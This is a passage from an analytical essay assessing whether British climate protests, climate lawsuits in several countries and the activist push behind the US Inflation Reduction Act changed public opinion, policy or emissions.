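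People are also unreliable when they say which organisations they have heard of. When the researchers asked about an organisation that did not exist, around 60 percent of respondents said they knew of it. Some people may have wanted to seem better informed and greener the second time. The survey may also have created some of the contrast by describing a radical group and a moderate one side by side.

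Even if the link is causal, it is small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are on the survey's original scale, that rise would account for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point increase in support.

### Experiments that point the other way

Experiments can supply the missing comparison group, and some have found that disruption does harm. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest of these, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel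 companies. More extreme protests caused larger falls. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group.

Smaller experiments have mostly found that disruptive protests lower people's opinion of the protesters but not their support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain, in which participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property but did not become less supportive of the wider climate movement. A survey experiment by Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, also found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

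The radical flank effect appears in some experiments but not others. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, on 485 people and about a British campus protest, the moderates gained support when a violent group was protesting alongside them. In the other, on 455 people and about an American campaign against fracking, the moderates did not gain significant support and the radicals lost support. Neither Extinction Rebellion nor Just Stop Oil was violent, so both results apply to them only loosely.

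In all these experiments, researchers write the stories, and real coverage may be quite different. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a collaborator, gives preliminary results from a trial designed to avoid this problem. The researchers gathered every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring the most widely read. About 26 people read each one, and the researchers compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

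| | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13 percent | +13 |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47 percent | +3 |
| Saw themselves as an environmentalist | 54 percent | −5 |

The changes appear to be in percentage points. The first is unsurprising, since people who have just read about a climate protest will have the environment in mind. The other two go in opposite directions. People may have been more willing to support a policy while not wanting to associate with protesters who glue themselves to roads. Vandeweerdt considers the policy result more important. Of twelve colleagues the researchers asked, six leaned the same way and five thought it was too close to call.

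The French and British results are hard to reconcile fully. The French study included damage to infrastructure, which is more extreme than most of what Just Stop Oil did, and its sample was large enough to detect small effects. British readers had also seen these protests for years, so one more article may have done little to change their views. Both experiments measured people's immediate reactions, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated articles add up or each fades within days.

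In the surveys and experiments, disruption reliably makes people notice the issue and dislike the protesters. It does not appear to have greatly increased or reduced support for climate policy in Britain.

### The 2019 net zero law

Few studies measure the effect of protest on emissions. Kenward and Brick cite one by Muñoz, Olzak and Soule (2018), which found that American states with more environmental protest between 1990 and 2007 later had lower emissions. Greener states probably have both more protesters and more politicians who would have cut emissions anyway, so the link may not be causal. Most American environmental protest in those years was legal and brief, unlike a ten-day blockade of a capital.

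Extinction Rebellion cleared its last roadblocks on 25 April 2019. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and the next day the Climate Change Committee advised the British government to aim for net zero emissions by 2050. Theresa May's government accepted the advice in June, and Parliament amended the Climate Change Act 2008 that month.

The committee's advice could not have been a response to the April 2019 protests. In April 2018, Claire Perry, the energy minister, said the government would ask for new advice after the UN's climate science panel reported on how to limit warming to 1.5°C. That report came out on 8 October, and she sent the request a week later. Extinction Rebellion held its first public protest on 31 October. By the time of the April protests, the committee had been working on its analysis for months.

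The protests might still have led the government to accept the advice sooner. Philip Hammond, the chancellor, warned May that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. She went ahead anyway, at a time when concern about the environment was unusually high, and the Commons approved the target without a vote. But May had already announced her resignation and wanted a legacy. Ministers also usually accepted the committee's advice. A net zero target for 2050 would probably have passed without Extinction Rebellion, though perhaps not that summer.

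Extinction Rebellion has a better claim to credit for the emergency declaration. "Climate emergency" was the group's phrase, the Commons vote came six days after its blockades ended, and Michael Gove, the environment secretary, met its representatives the day before the vote. But it shares the credit with Bristol's council, which had declared an emergency in November 2018, and with Greta Thunberg, who started the school strikes and spoke in Parliament during the April protests. Labour's motion declaring the emergency had no legal force.

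Six parliamentary committees then set up a 108-member citizens' assembly on how to reach net zero, which reported in 2020. The idea was recognisably Extinction Rebellion's, but the assembly could only advise, and its task was to meet the 2050 target rather than the 2025 target the group had wanted. Kenward and Brick conclude that the rise in public concern did not obviously change public policy.

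### New laws and long sentences

In October 2019, soon after Extinction Rebellion's greatest success, some of its supporters climbed onto a commuter train at Canning Town, in a poor and ethnically mixed part of London, and angry passengers dragged them off. Kenward and Brick think the incident probably damaged the group's popularity, and they cite research showing that its growth tailed off afterwards.

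At the start of 2023, Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. That April it held four days of legal demonstrations around Parliament, which Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth felt able to join. Tens of thousands of people came, but the government ignored their demands.

Just Stop Oil continued its disruptive protests and faced tougher laws. A 2022 act let judges jail people for up to ten years for causing a public nuisance. Another, in 2023, created offences of "locking on" (attaching oneself to people, objects or buildings) and interfering with key national infrastructure. It also let police stop and search people for equipment such as glue and padlocks. The policing commentator Graham Wettone told Sky News that these laws gave officers more tactics and more offences to consider, in a report carried by Gold Radio as *Direct action group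 Just Stop Oil holds final protest* (2025).

In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of both groups, to five years in prison for conspiring to block the M25 in November 2022. Four others got four years each. The five had planned the blockade on a video call. The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* reports that these were the longest sentences British courts had ever given for non-violent civil disobedience. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and the others' to between two and a half and three.

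The theory of mass arrest assumed that jailing large numbers of peaceful people would embarrass a government. British ministers found it fairly easy, because most voters disliked the protesters. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 36 percent of adults had a very unfavourable view of Just Stop Oil and 4 percent a very favourable one. The new laws, which may be the clearest legal change that either group brought about, also apply to every other protest movement, including those unrelated to the climate. Opinion studies don't measure this harm.

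Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end direct action, and it held its last march on 26 April. It said the campaign had succeeded. Oscar Berglund, who studies social policy and civil disobedience, told Sky News that the group stopped because only about 17 percent of the public broadly supported it, too few for it to keep recruiting, and because the police had become much tougher. Hallam thought the group's impact had been "marginal" and blamed political leaders.

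### Did Just Stop Oil end new licences?

Just Stop Oil based its claim of success on Labour's 2024 manifesto promise not to issue licences to explore new oil and gas fields. Labour won the election that July. The group said its demand was now government policy and that four billion barrels would stay under the North Sea as a result. The government strongly denied any link between the group and the policy.

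The idea behind the pledge predates Just Stop Oil, which formed in February 2022. *Why banning new North Sea oil and gas*, a Carbon Brief factcheck on the pledge (Dunne, 2023), traces the idea to 2021, when Keir Starmer, then the opposition leader, told the Guardian that Labour would set a "hard-edged timetable" for ending exploration. The International Energy Agency also said in 2021 that a world on course for net zero by 2050 had no room for new oil and gas expansion. France, Ireland, Portugal and Denmark had already announced an end to new licences.

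The protests could still have pushed Labour from a vague timetable to a firm promise. Starmer hinted at an end to new licences in January 2023, and newspapers reported the plan that May, after a year of Just Stop Oil protests. But respectable sources also called for an end date for licensing, including more than 700 academics, a parliamentary committee with a Conservative chair, and a net zero review by the former Conservative energy minister Chris Skidmore. Starmer publicly opposed the road blockades. No document or participant's account shows that Just Stop Oil influenced the decision, whereas Miliband openly credited Friends of the Earth in 2006.

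Labour's opponents did use the group's reputation against the party. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said that "eco-zealots at Just Stop Oil" appeared to be writing Starmer's energy policy, and his energy secretary called it a "Just Stop Oil plan". The attack does not seem to have done much damage. In a YouGov poll from the end of May 2023, 40 percent of adults supported the pledge and 22 percent opposed it, and more Conservative voters were for it than against it. Labour kept the policy and won the 2024 election, though it had many other advantages.

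The figure of four billion barrels is also doubtful. It equals the oil in about twelve fields the size of Rosebank, Britain's largest undeveloped oilfield. Dunne reports that a new licence takes an average of 28 years to produce any oil or gas, so most of those barrels would have been produced after 2050, if companies ever found them. As with Keystone XL, other producers would have replaced some of the lost supply.

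### The licensing policy in 2026

Labour has kept its manifesto promise not to issue new licences for oil and gas exploration. *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2025), a tracker by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, had found none when it was last updated in October 2026. On 4 November the government introduced a bill to make the ban permanent (UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). The bill would remove the regulator's power to issue new licences, according to Enerdata's *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas* (2026). A future Parliament could restore that power only by passing another law.

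Some new drilling could still go ahead under the ban. Argus Media's *UK to introduce Energy Independence Bill* (2026) reports that the King's Speech in May promised new "Transitional Energy Certificates" alongside it. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) says these would let companies drill next to fields they already hold if they can connect to existing equipment. Officials expect the certificates to add little production, because most of the North Sea's undeveloped oil and gas is in areas already licensed to companies. By the same reasoning, a ban on new licences will not keep much of that oil and gas in the ground.

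Just Stop Oil had asked the government to end licensing and to refuse consent for new development and production. Refusing consent would have stopped projects that already had licences. On 21 October 2026 the government approved one of these, the Jackdaw gas field east of Aberdeen. *What to know about the debate around oil and gas drilling* (Hui, 2026) describes the decision as a key test for Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister this year.

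The Rosebank oilfield is the bigger test. It would produce about 70,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, and its owners had to apply again after campaigners won in court (MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026)). The owners expected approval by the end of 2026. In early December the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, postponed the decision until 2027, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Why is the UK delaying a decision on Rosebank oil until 2027?* (2026). Labour MPs disagree about the field, and Burnham says the government is taking extra time to get the decision right (PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026)).

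The ban has opponents outside Labour too. Holyrood's *Government rejects calls for new oil and gas licences* quotes Claire Coutinho, the Conservative energy spokeswoman, calling the government's position "utterly deluded". Holyrood reported in November that John Swinney, Scotland's first minister, also opposes the ban.

Ministers seem to prefer to talk about parts of the bill other than the licence ban. When Fahnbulleh opened the Commons debate on 2 December, her department's announcement, *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026), promised action on rogue landlords, energy companies and gas standing charges but did not mention the ban.

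## Climate litigation

In January 2025 a Scottish judge ruled that the government had unlawfully approved two North Sea fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank. Greenpeace and Uplift, a group that campaigns against North Sea drilling, had brought the cases without needing to persuade ministers or change public opinion. Just Stop Oil's blockades had not achieved such a result.

Lawsuits are partly an inside strategy and partly an outside one. The people who sue often have no access to the minister or chief executive whose decision they want to change. But they work within the rules of the courts, and if they win, the people in power have to respond. Some claimants are hardly outsiders, since American states and cities bring many of the biggest cases. Courts have limited power because judges mostly apply laws that others wrote, and a legislature that dislikes a ruling can often change those laws.

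Some climate lawsuits, such as Beyond Coal's, concern single power plants. In others, claimants have tried to make governments use existing laws, to enforce a state's duty to protect its citizens, to make a company cut its emissions, or to overturn the approval of new oil, gas and coal projects.

### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 several small environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that it judges may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that Congress had not meant the Act to cover climate change. Massachusetts sued, along with eleven other states and several cities and campaign groups.

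In Massachusetts v. EPA, the government had a decent argument that the courts should not hear the case. Claimants in American federal courts must show that the defendant harmed them and that a ruling would help. Massachusetts was losing coastline to the rising sea, but new American cars produce a small share of the world's emissions, so limiting their emissions would not save its beaches. In April 2007 the Supreme Court decided, by 5 votes to 4, that slowing the damage was enough. It also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The ruling required the EPA to decide whether these gases endangered people, or to give a reason grounded in the Act for not deciding, but it did not order the agency to regulate them.

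George W. Bush's administration put the decision off. Barack Obama's EPA issued an "endangerment finding" in December 2009 and the first vehicle standards the next year. It expected the standards to avoid about 960 million tonnes of emissions over the lifetimes of the cars and light trucks sold from 2012 to 2016. Not all of that reduction can be attributed to the lawsuit, because in December 2007 Congress had separately required new vehicles to average at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020. The EPA's standards reached roughly that level in 2016, so at first they mostly brought an existing requirement forward by four years, though later standards went well beyond it.

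The finding had less effect on power plant emissions. Obama's Clean Power Plan aimed to cut them to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect, but power plants reached that level by about 2019 anyway, largely because gas was replacing coal.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 Donald Trump's EPA rescinded the finding and the vehicle standards that depended on it. According to Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, the Grantham Research Institute's annual survey, the agency's main argument is that it never had the legal authority to make the finding, and that its predecessors had relied on a "profound misreading" of the 2007 judgment. The agency also argues that regulating American emissions would make no material difference to the climate, which is close to the argument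 the Supreme Court rejected in 2007.

Opponents first sued on 18 February, and dozens of states, cities and campaign groups followed. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and public health groups filed another suit in June over the procedure the EPA used. In the main case, the federal appeals court in Washington still had no timetable for the central arguments as of mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a website hostile to climate regulation.

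The challengers caused some of the delay. On 29 July about 20 states, together with cities and environmental groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. In their motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), they complained that the agency first relied on a report by climate sceptics and then substituted new calculations without disclosing the methods and data. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the complaint trivial. He suspects the court of stalling until 2029, when a Democratic president might take office (*Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton, 2026).

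Whatever the court's motives, the challengers have good reason to fear a quick ruling. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Supreme Court. If their successors decide that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, a future president could not restore the rules without a new law from Congress. But delay also works against the challengers, because carmakers can sell vehicles free of the federal limits for as long as the repeal stands.

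### Urgenda and the Dutch state

In 2013, Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and nearly 900 citizens sued the Dutch government, arguing that the state had a duty of care to protect people from the danger of climate change, which it openly acknowledged. No statute specified how far the government had to cut emissions by 2020. It had dropped an earlier goal of 30 percent below 1990 levels and expected to achieve about 17 percent, though it had accepted in UN negotiations that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020.

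In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent, the bottom of that range, but let it choose the policies. The appeal court upheld the order in 2018, and the Dutch Supreme Court did so in December 2019. Both higher courts relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The government appealed and did fairly little at first. Its most important early measure was to close the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years ahead of schedule. In April 2020 it announced a package costing about €3 billion, and many of the ideas in it came from a list Urgenda had drawn up. The government also lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways, mainly because of a separate ruling on nitrogen pollution, though accounts of the Urgenda case sometimes include it among the measures that followed.

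Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5 percent below their 1990 level, so the state met the order with half a percentage point, or about 1 million tonnes, to spare. In 2019 they had been only 18 percent below. Without the pandemic, the state would very probably have missed the target. In November 2019 the government's environmental assessment agency had forecast a cut of about 23 percent for 2020, which already included the Hemweg closure. The remaining 2.5 points, roughly 5.5 million tonnes, came from things the agency had not foreseen. Road traffic and other transport emitted about 4 million tonnes less than the year before, mostly because of lockdowns. A mild winter, cheap gas and the April package account for the rest.

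The state might also have missed the target without the lawsuit. The Hemweg coal plant had a capacity of about 650 MW. On the assumptions used earlier for an American coal unit (half of maximum output, with gas plants replacing it), closing it avoided about 1.8 million tonnes of emissions in 2020. That is less than 1 percent of Dutch emissions in 1990, but more than the margin by which the state met the order. Some of these emissions may have moved abroad, because other companies in the European Union's cap-and-trade system could use the plant's permits. In 2021 Dutch emissions rose by about 2 percent, back above the level the courts had set for 2020.

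Urgenda probably had more effect through the lawsuits it inspired than directly. Setzer and Higham count at least 163 suits filed between 2015 and 2025 that challenge a government's climate policy as a whole. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to future generations, and within weeks the government proposed raising its 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent. The government was also under electoral pressure, with the Greens doing well four months before an election. In 2024 South Korea's constitutional court ordered the legislature to set targets for 2031 to 2049. The legislature missed the February 2026 deadline, but a lawyer for the young claimants thinks the ruling helped produce a stronger national target for 2035.

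The Dutch state lost a second case in January 2026, when a court found that it had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, by doing too little to cut emissions or to protect them from climate change. The government appealed and asked to suspend its obligation to draft binding national targets in the meantime. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, reports that the appeal court refused the request on 24 November.

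The Bonaire judges drew on a July 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The court concluded that international law obliges governments to take stringent measures against climate change, to act fairly and in line with the science, and to regulate private companies. The opinion is not binding. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8 to welcome it, with the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those voting against. Lawyers have been quick to cite the opinion, but it may not have changed any outcomes yet. Setzer and Higham note that judges have so far used it to reinforce conclusions they could already support with domestic or regional law.

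### Milieudefensie v. Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, tried to extend Urgenda's argument to a company, Shell. Dutch civil law requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to harm others, and Milieudefensie argued that human rights law helps to define what is reasonable for an oil company. In May 2021 a court in The Hague agreed and ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent from the 2019 level by 2030. The target included emissions from customers burning Shell's products, which are most of the total, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to cut those.

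Shell appealed but had to start complying immediately. That October it promised to halve emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016, and by 2023 it had cut them by 31 percent. It also sold its oil business in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield, to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion. A sale like that lowers the seller's emissions without closing any wells. Shell had reasons besides the lawsuit for both decisions. By 2024 it was weakening its climate targets while the order was still in force.

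The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which any one company should cut its customers' emissions. It also doubted that the order would work. Shell resells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, so it could comply by giving up some of that trade, and a competitor would sell the same fuel instead. Opponents of the Keystone XL pipeline faced the same problem.

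The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) says there is a solid legal basis for requiring Shell to cut emissions by a specific percentage. Shell argues that lawmakers should set such limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). It also argues that a binding target would be "ineffective and counter-productive", in the words of Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, which would leave Shell about three years to make any cuts by 2030.

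Milieudefensie has filed a second suit asking the courts to stop Shell from investing in new oil and gas fields. It builds on the appeal judges' remark that such investments might conflict with Shell's duty of care. Compliance with such an order would be easier to check than compliance with a required percentage cut in emissions, though other producers could still develop the fields Shell gave up.

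Courts elsewhere disagree about how much they can require of companies. In March 2026 Germany's highest civil court dismissed suits that would have stopped BMW and Mercedes from selling new petrol and diesel cars after 2030, because it thought only the legislature could set a carbon budget for a company. But in June a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*).

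### Finch and the oilfields

Sarah Finch's case concerned a single planning decision. In 2019 Surrey County Council allowed a company to produce oil for more than 20 years at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport. British law, following an EU directive, requires planners to assess the environmental effects of a large project before they approve it. The council had counted about 140,000 tonnes of emissions from the site itself but left out the emissions from burning the oil, which would be about 10.6 million tonnes, some 75 times as much.

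In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the assessment was unlawful, because the oil would inevitably be burned. The ruling still allows a council or minister to approve the project if they count the emissions properly.

Some of the delayed projects have stopped. Horse Hill is no longer producing, and Setzer and Higham report that its developer has not submitted a new assessment. The developers of a planned coal mine in Cumbria dropped the project after losing their permission, but a Singaporean investor is now seeking compensation from the British government.

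Litigation has delayed two larger fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, but has not yet stopped either. The Scottish ruling on them applied the same principle but let construction continue while the government reconsidered. Ministers published guidance on how to count the emissions from burning oil and gas, and in October 2026 they approved Jackdaw again. They have not yet decided on Rosebank. Even at Horse Hill, the emissions avoided will be less than 10.6 million tonnes if other producers supply some of the oil instead.

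Similar arguments have succeeded in Norway, where an appeal court upheld a ruling against the approval of three North Sea fields. They have failed in the United States, where the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that officials approving a railway to carry crude oil from Utah did not have to consider the emissions from extracting and refining the oil.

The Finch principle could also slow clean energy. A wind farm has emissions too, from making the turbines and disturbing the land, and an opponent can sue over a failure to count them. An official British review in 2025 recommended exempting low-carbon electricity projects from the principle. Some environmental lawyers question whether such an exemption would be legal, but campaigners seem to have little reason to want wind farms to face the same obstacles as oil wells.

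### Who pays for the damage?

In their climate lawsuits, American cities and states have mostly sought money from oil companies. In 2018 the city of Boulder and two Colorado counties, Boulder and San Miguel, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor for the costs of climate change. Claimants have filed more than 30 such suits over the past decade, many of them alleging that the companies deceived the public about the dangers of their products. No claimant has yet won damages. If claimants began to win, the companies would presumably raise their prices to cover the cost, and the increase would work a little like a carbon tax.

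The companies say that federal law overrides these claims, because one state's courts should not set national climate policy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in a case from Honolulu in January 2025, as the Biden administration had advised. It later agreed to hear the Boulder case, with the Trump administration supporting the companies. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments at the hearing on 5 October 2026. The justices could decide that the appeal came too early, since Colorado's courts have not finished with the case. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed. The court normally decides its cases by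 the end of June.

The repeal of the endangerment finding may have helped Boulder. In 2011 the Supreme Court stopped several states from suing power companies over their emissions under federal common law, because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those emissions. The EPA now says it lacks the authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, which makes it harder for oil companies to argue that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state law. They can still argue that pollution crossing state borders is a federal matter whether or not the EPA regulates it.

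### What the counts and share prices show

Setzer and Higham count more than 3,600 climate cases since 1986, in 62 countries. Claimants filed 249 of them in 2025, including 151 in the United States. The success rate depends heavily on what the claimants want.

| Type of case | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Against governments, decided by a country's highest court since 2015 | 215 | More than half favoured climate action |
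| The subset challenging a government's climate policy as a whole | 49 | 18 favourable, 31 unfavourable |
| Seeking damages or emissions cuts from companies, with an important early ruling since 2020 | 30 | Half could proceed |
| Over misleading climate claims, filed since 2015 | 226 | Claimants won more than 65 percent of those decided |

Urgenda's victory was therefore unusual for its type. The rates do not give the odds for a new case, because campaigners choose which cases to bring and where. Two climate foundations helped fund the survey. It classifies rulings by whether they support climate action, but a ruling can do so without reducing emissions. Its review of the research concludes that nobody can yet say with confidence when climate litigation has effects outside the courtroom.

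Sato and colleagues (2024) studied how 108 climate lawsuits affected the share prices of 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe. They compared each company's share price around a filing or ruling with the price expected from movements in the wider market. On average, a new case or an unfavourable decision lowered the company's value by 0.41 percent. For the largest fossil fuel producers, the fall was 0.57 percent after a filing and 1.5 percent after a defeat.

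For a company worth $200 billion, 1.5 percent is $3 billion, far more than it would spend on lawyers. But oil shares often move that much in a day, and the companies have lost few cases. Investors might also have expected the company to produce less oil, or just to pay compensation and carry on, and the fall doesn't show which. Voeten (2025) provides more direct evidence that investors expect rulings to change policy. When claimants won cases against governments, renewable energy shares rose and coal shares fell.

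### Attempts to close the courts

Opponents of climate policy sue too. Setzer and Higham classify 31 of the cases filed in 2025, about 12 percent, as attempts to delay or undo climate action. All but four were in the United States. The federal government sued New York and Vermont over laws that would make fossil fuel companies pay into funds for climate damage, and it tried unsuccessfully to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing oil companies.

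Some of these suits get results without a ruling. In February 2026 Vanguard settled the antitrust case that Texas and other states had brought over its stakes in coal companies. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $29.5 million and to stop supporting shareholders' environmental proposals. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline company Energy Transfer $667 million over protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, and a judge later cut the sum by about half. Greenpeace can afford good lawyers, so the threat of such a case may discourage smaller groups more.

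The most direct response to climate litigation is to block it by law. New Zealand's government has announced a law to shield companies from climate liability, after the country's Supreme Court let a Māori landowner's suit against several large emitters proceed. Bavaria has proposed something similar in Germany. In 2025, a German court rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the power company RWE because it thought a flood was too unlikely to reach his house, but it also said that such claims were possible in principle.

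In April 2026 Republican senators introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which would end pending suits like Boulder's and block state laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. The act would protect oil companies even if they lost at the Supreme Court. Under the Senate's normal rules the bill needs 60 votes, the same requirement that stopped cap-and-trade, and it lapses in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

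## The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The act put about $370 billion into clean energy and other climate measures over ten years, more than any earlier American law. No Republican in Congress voted for it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to repeal much of it.

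Young protesters, professional lobbyists and Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia have all received credit for the Inflation Reduction Act. They did most of their work at different stages: the protesters in moving climate up the Democratic Party's agenda, the lobbyists in choosing the policy, and Manchin in securing the last vote.

### From a sit-in to a party platform

On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House, members of the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become speaker. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected congresswoman from New York, joined them. HuffPost reported that the protesters wanted a committee to draft a Green New Deal by 2020, with no members who took fossil fuel money. The Green New Deal, named after Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, combined fast emissions cuts with public investment, guaranteed jobs and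 a larger welfare state.

Pelosi said the protesters had "inspired" her, and she revived an old climate committee, but without the power to write legislation. Sunrise returned in December with more than 1,000 people, and police arrested 143 of them, according to Sunrise Movement's *1000+ Youth Sit-in, 143 Arrested Demanding Dem Leadership Back Green New Deal* (2018).

In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez introduced a non-binding Green New Deal resolution with Senator Ed Markey, whose cap-and-trade bill had failed in 2010. When Republicans forced a vote on it in the Senate, nobody voted in favour and most Democrats voted "present". Still, candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination then competed over climate plans, and Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington State, made climate change the centre of his campaign.

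Joe Biden won the nomination and set up a joint task force with Bernie Sanders, his main rival, to unite the party. Ocasio-Cortez co-chaired the climate panel, and Sunrise's co-founder Varshini Prakash sat on it. The panel recommended carbon-free electricity by 2035 (Aton, 2020, *Biden has a new climate road map. Here's what's missing*). Biden had not previously set a date for ending emissions from electricity, and he adopted this one in his platform. Many of the panel's other ideas came from the campaigns of Inslee and Elizabeth Warren.

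This is a fairly traceable case of outsiders changing a candidate's position, although by then they were negotiating inside Biden's campaign. Their influence had limits. Six of the nine members were Biden supporters, his staff steered the discussion, and the recommendations left out a ban on fracking, a spending figure and any mention of the Green New Deal.

Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, was moving in the same direction. In December 2018 he wrote in the Washington Post that any infrastructure bill should invest heavily in clean energy. His policy director, Gerry Petrella, told Dumain (2023), in *Q&A*, that there was "so much pressure in our party" to act. The Intercept's *How Climate Activists Pushed the "Left Edge of the Possible"* (2021) suggests that Schumer, a New Yorker like Ocasio-Cortez, feared losing a primary himself after she beat a senior House Democrat in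 one.

### Subsidies instead of a carbon price

Petrella says that Democrats had been through the "wars over cap and trade" and wanted to offer incentives instead of penalties. Reconciliation also favored subsidies, because it allows taxes and spending but not ordinary regulation. But a carbon tax would have qualified too, so the choice of subsidies was mainly political.

The subsidies themselves owed little to the protesters. Senator Ron Wyden, who designed the tax credits, had worked on them for a decade. Slow Boring's *How the Green New Deal became the Inflation Reduction Act*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, traces the investment-only approach to moderates such as the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions. The Green New Deal's advocates had also wanted standards and justice, which Yglesias thinks "basically died on the vine".

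Unions had more influence on the details. The Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers had founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 to settle disputes between environmentalists and labour. By the time of the negotiations, it had 13 member organisations and a "no surprises" rule, which required members to warn each other before taking a public position the other side disliked. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate, jobs, and growth* (2023), the alliance got Congress to tie the size of the tax credits to wages and apprenticeships.

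A wind farm whose builders did not meet those conditions could claim only a fifth of the full credit, which was about $27.50 per megawatt-hour. For a 100 MW wind farm running at 35 percent of its capacity, the full credit came to about $8.4 million a year and the reduced credit to about $1.7 million.

Evergreen Action, founded by Inslee's former staff, campaigned for a stronger measure that would have paid power companies to increase their share of clean electricity every year and fined those that fell short. The measure was written as a $150 billion spending programme to fit the budget rules.

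Schumer's office also relied on modellers. Petrella says Schumer kept asking whether the bill would bring emissions more than 40 percent below their 2005 level, and that the staff re-ran the numbers whenever a senator added or removed something. If the projected cut fell to 38 percent, they looked for another programme to make up the difference.

### Manchin

Democrats won both of Georgia's Senate seats in January 2021, which gave them 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. They needed all 50 votes, including that of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose family owned a coal business and who had once shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a campaign advertisement.

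In the autumn of 2021 Manchin killed the payments to power companies and got the party to halve its $3.5 trillion package of climate and social spending. That December he went on Fox News to reject what was left, citing inflation and the national debt. He later said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the "catapult" for his return to negotiations, according to an article excerpted in Hot Air's *The Sinema-Manchin split that shaped Dems' deal* (2022). The invasion let him present clean energy and more oil and gas drilling as parts of the same policy.

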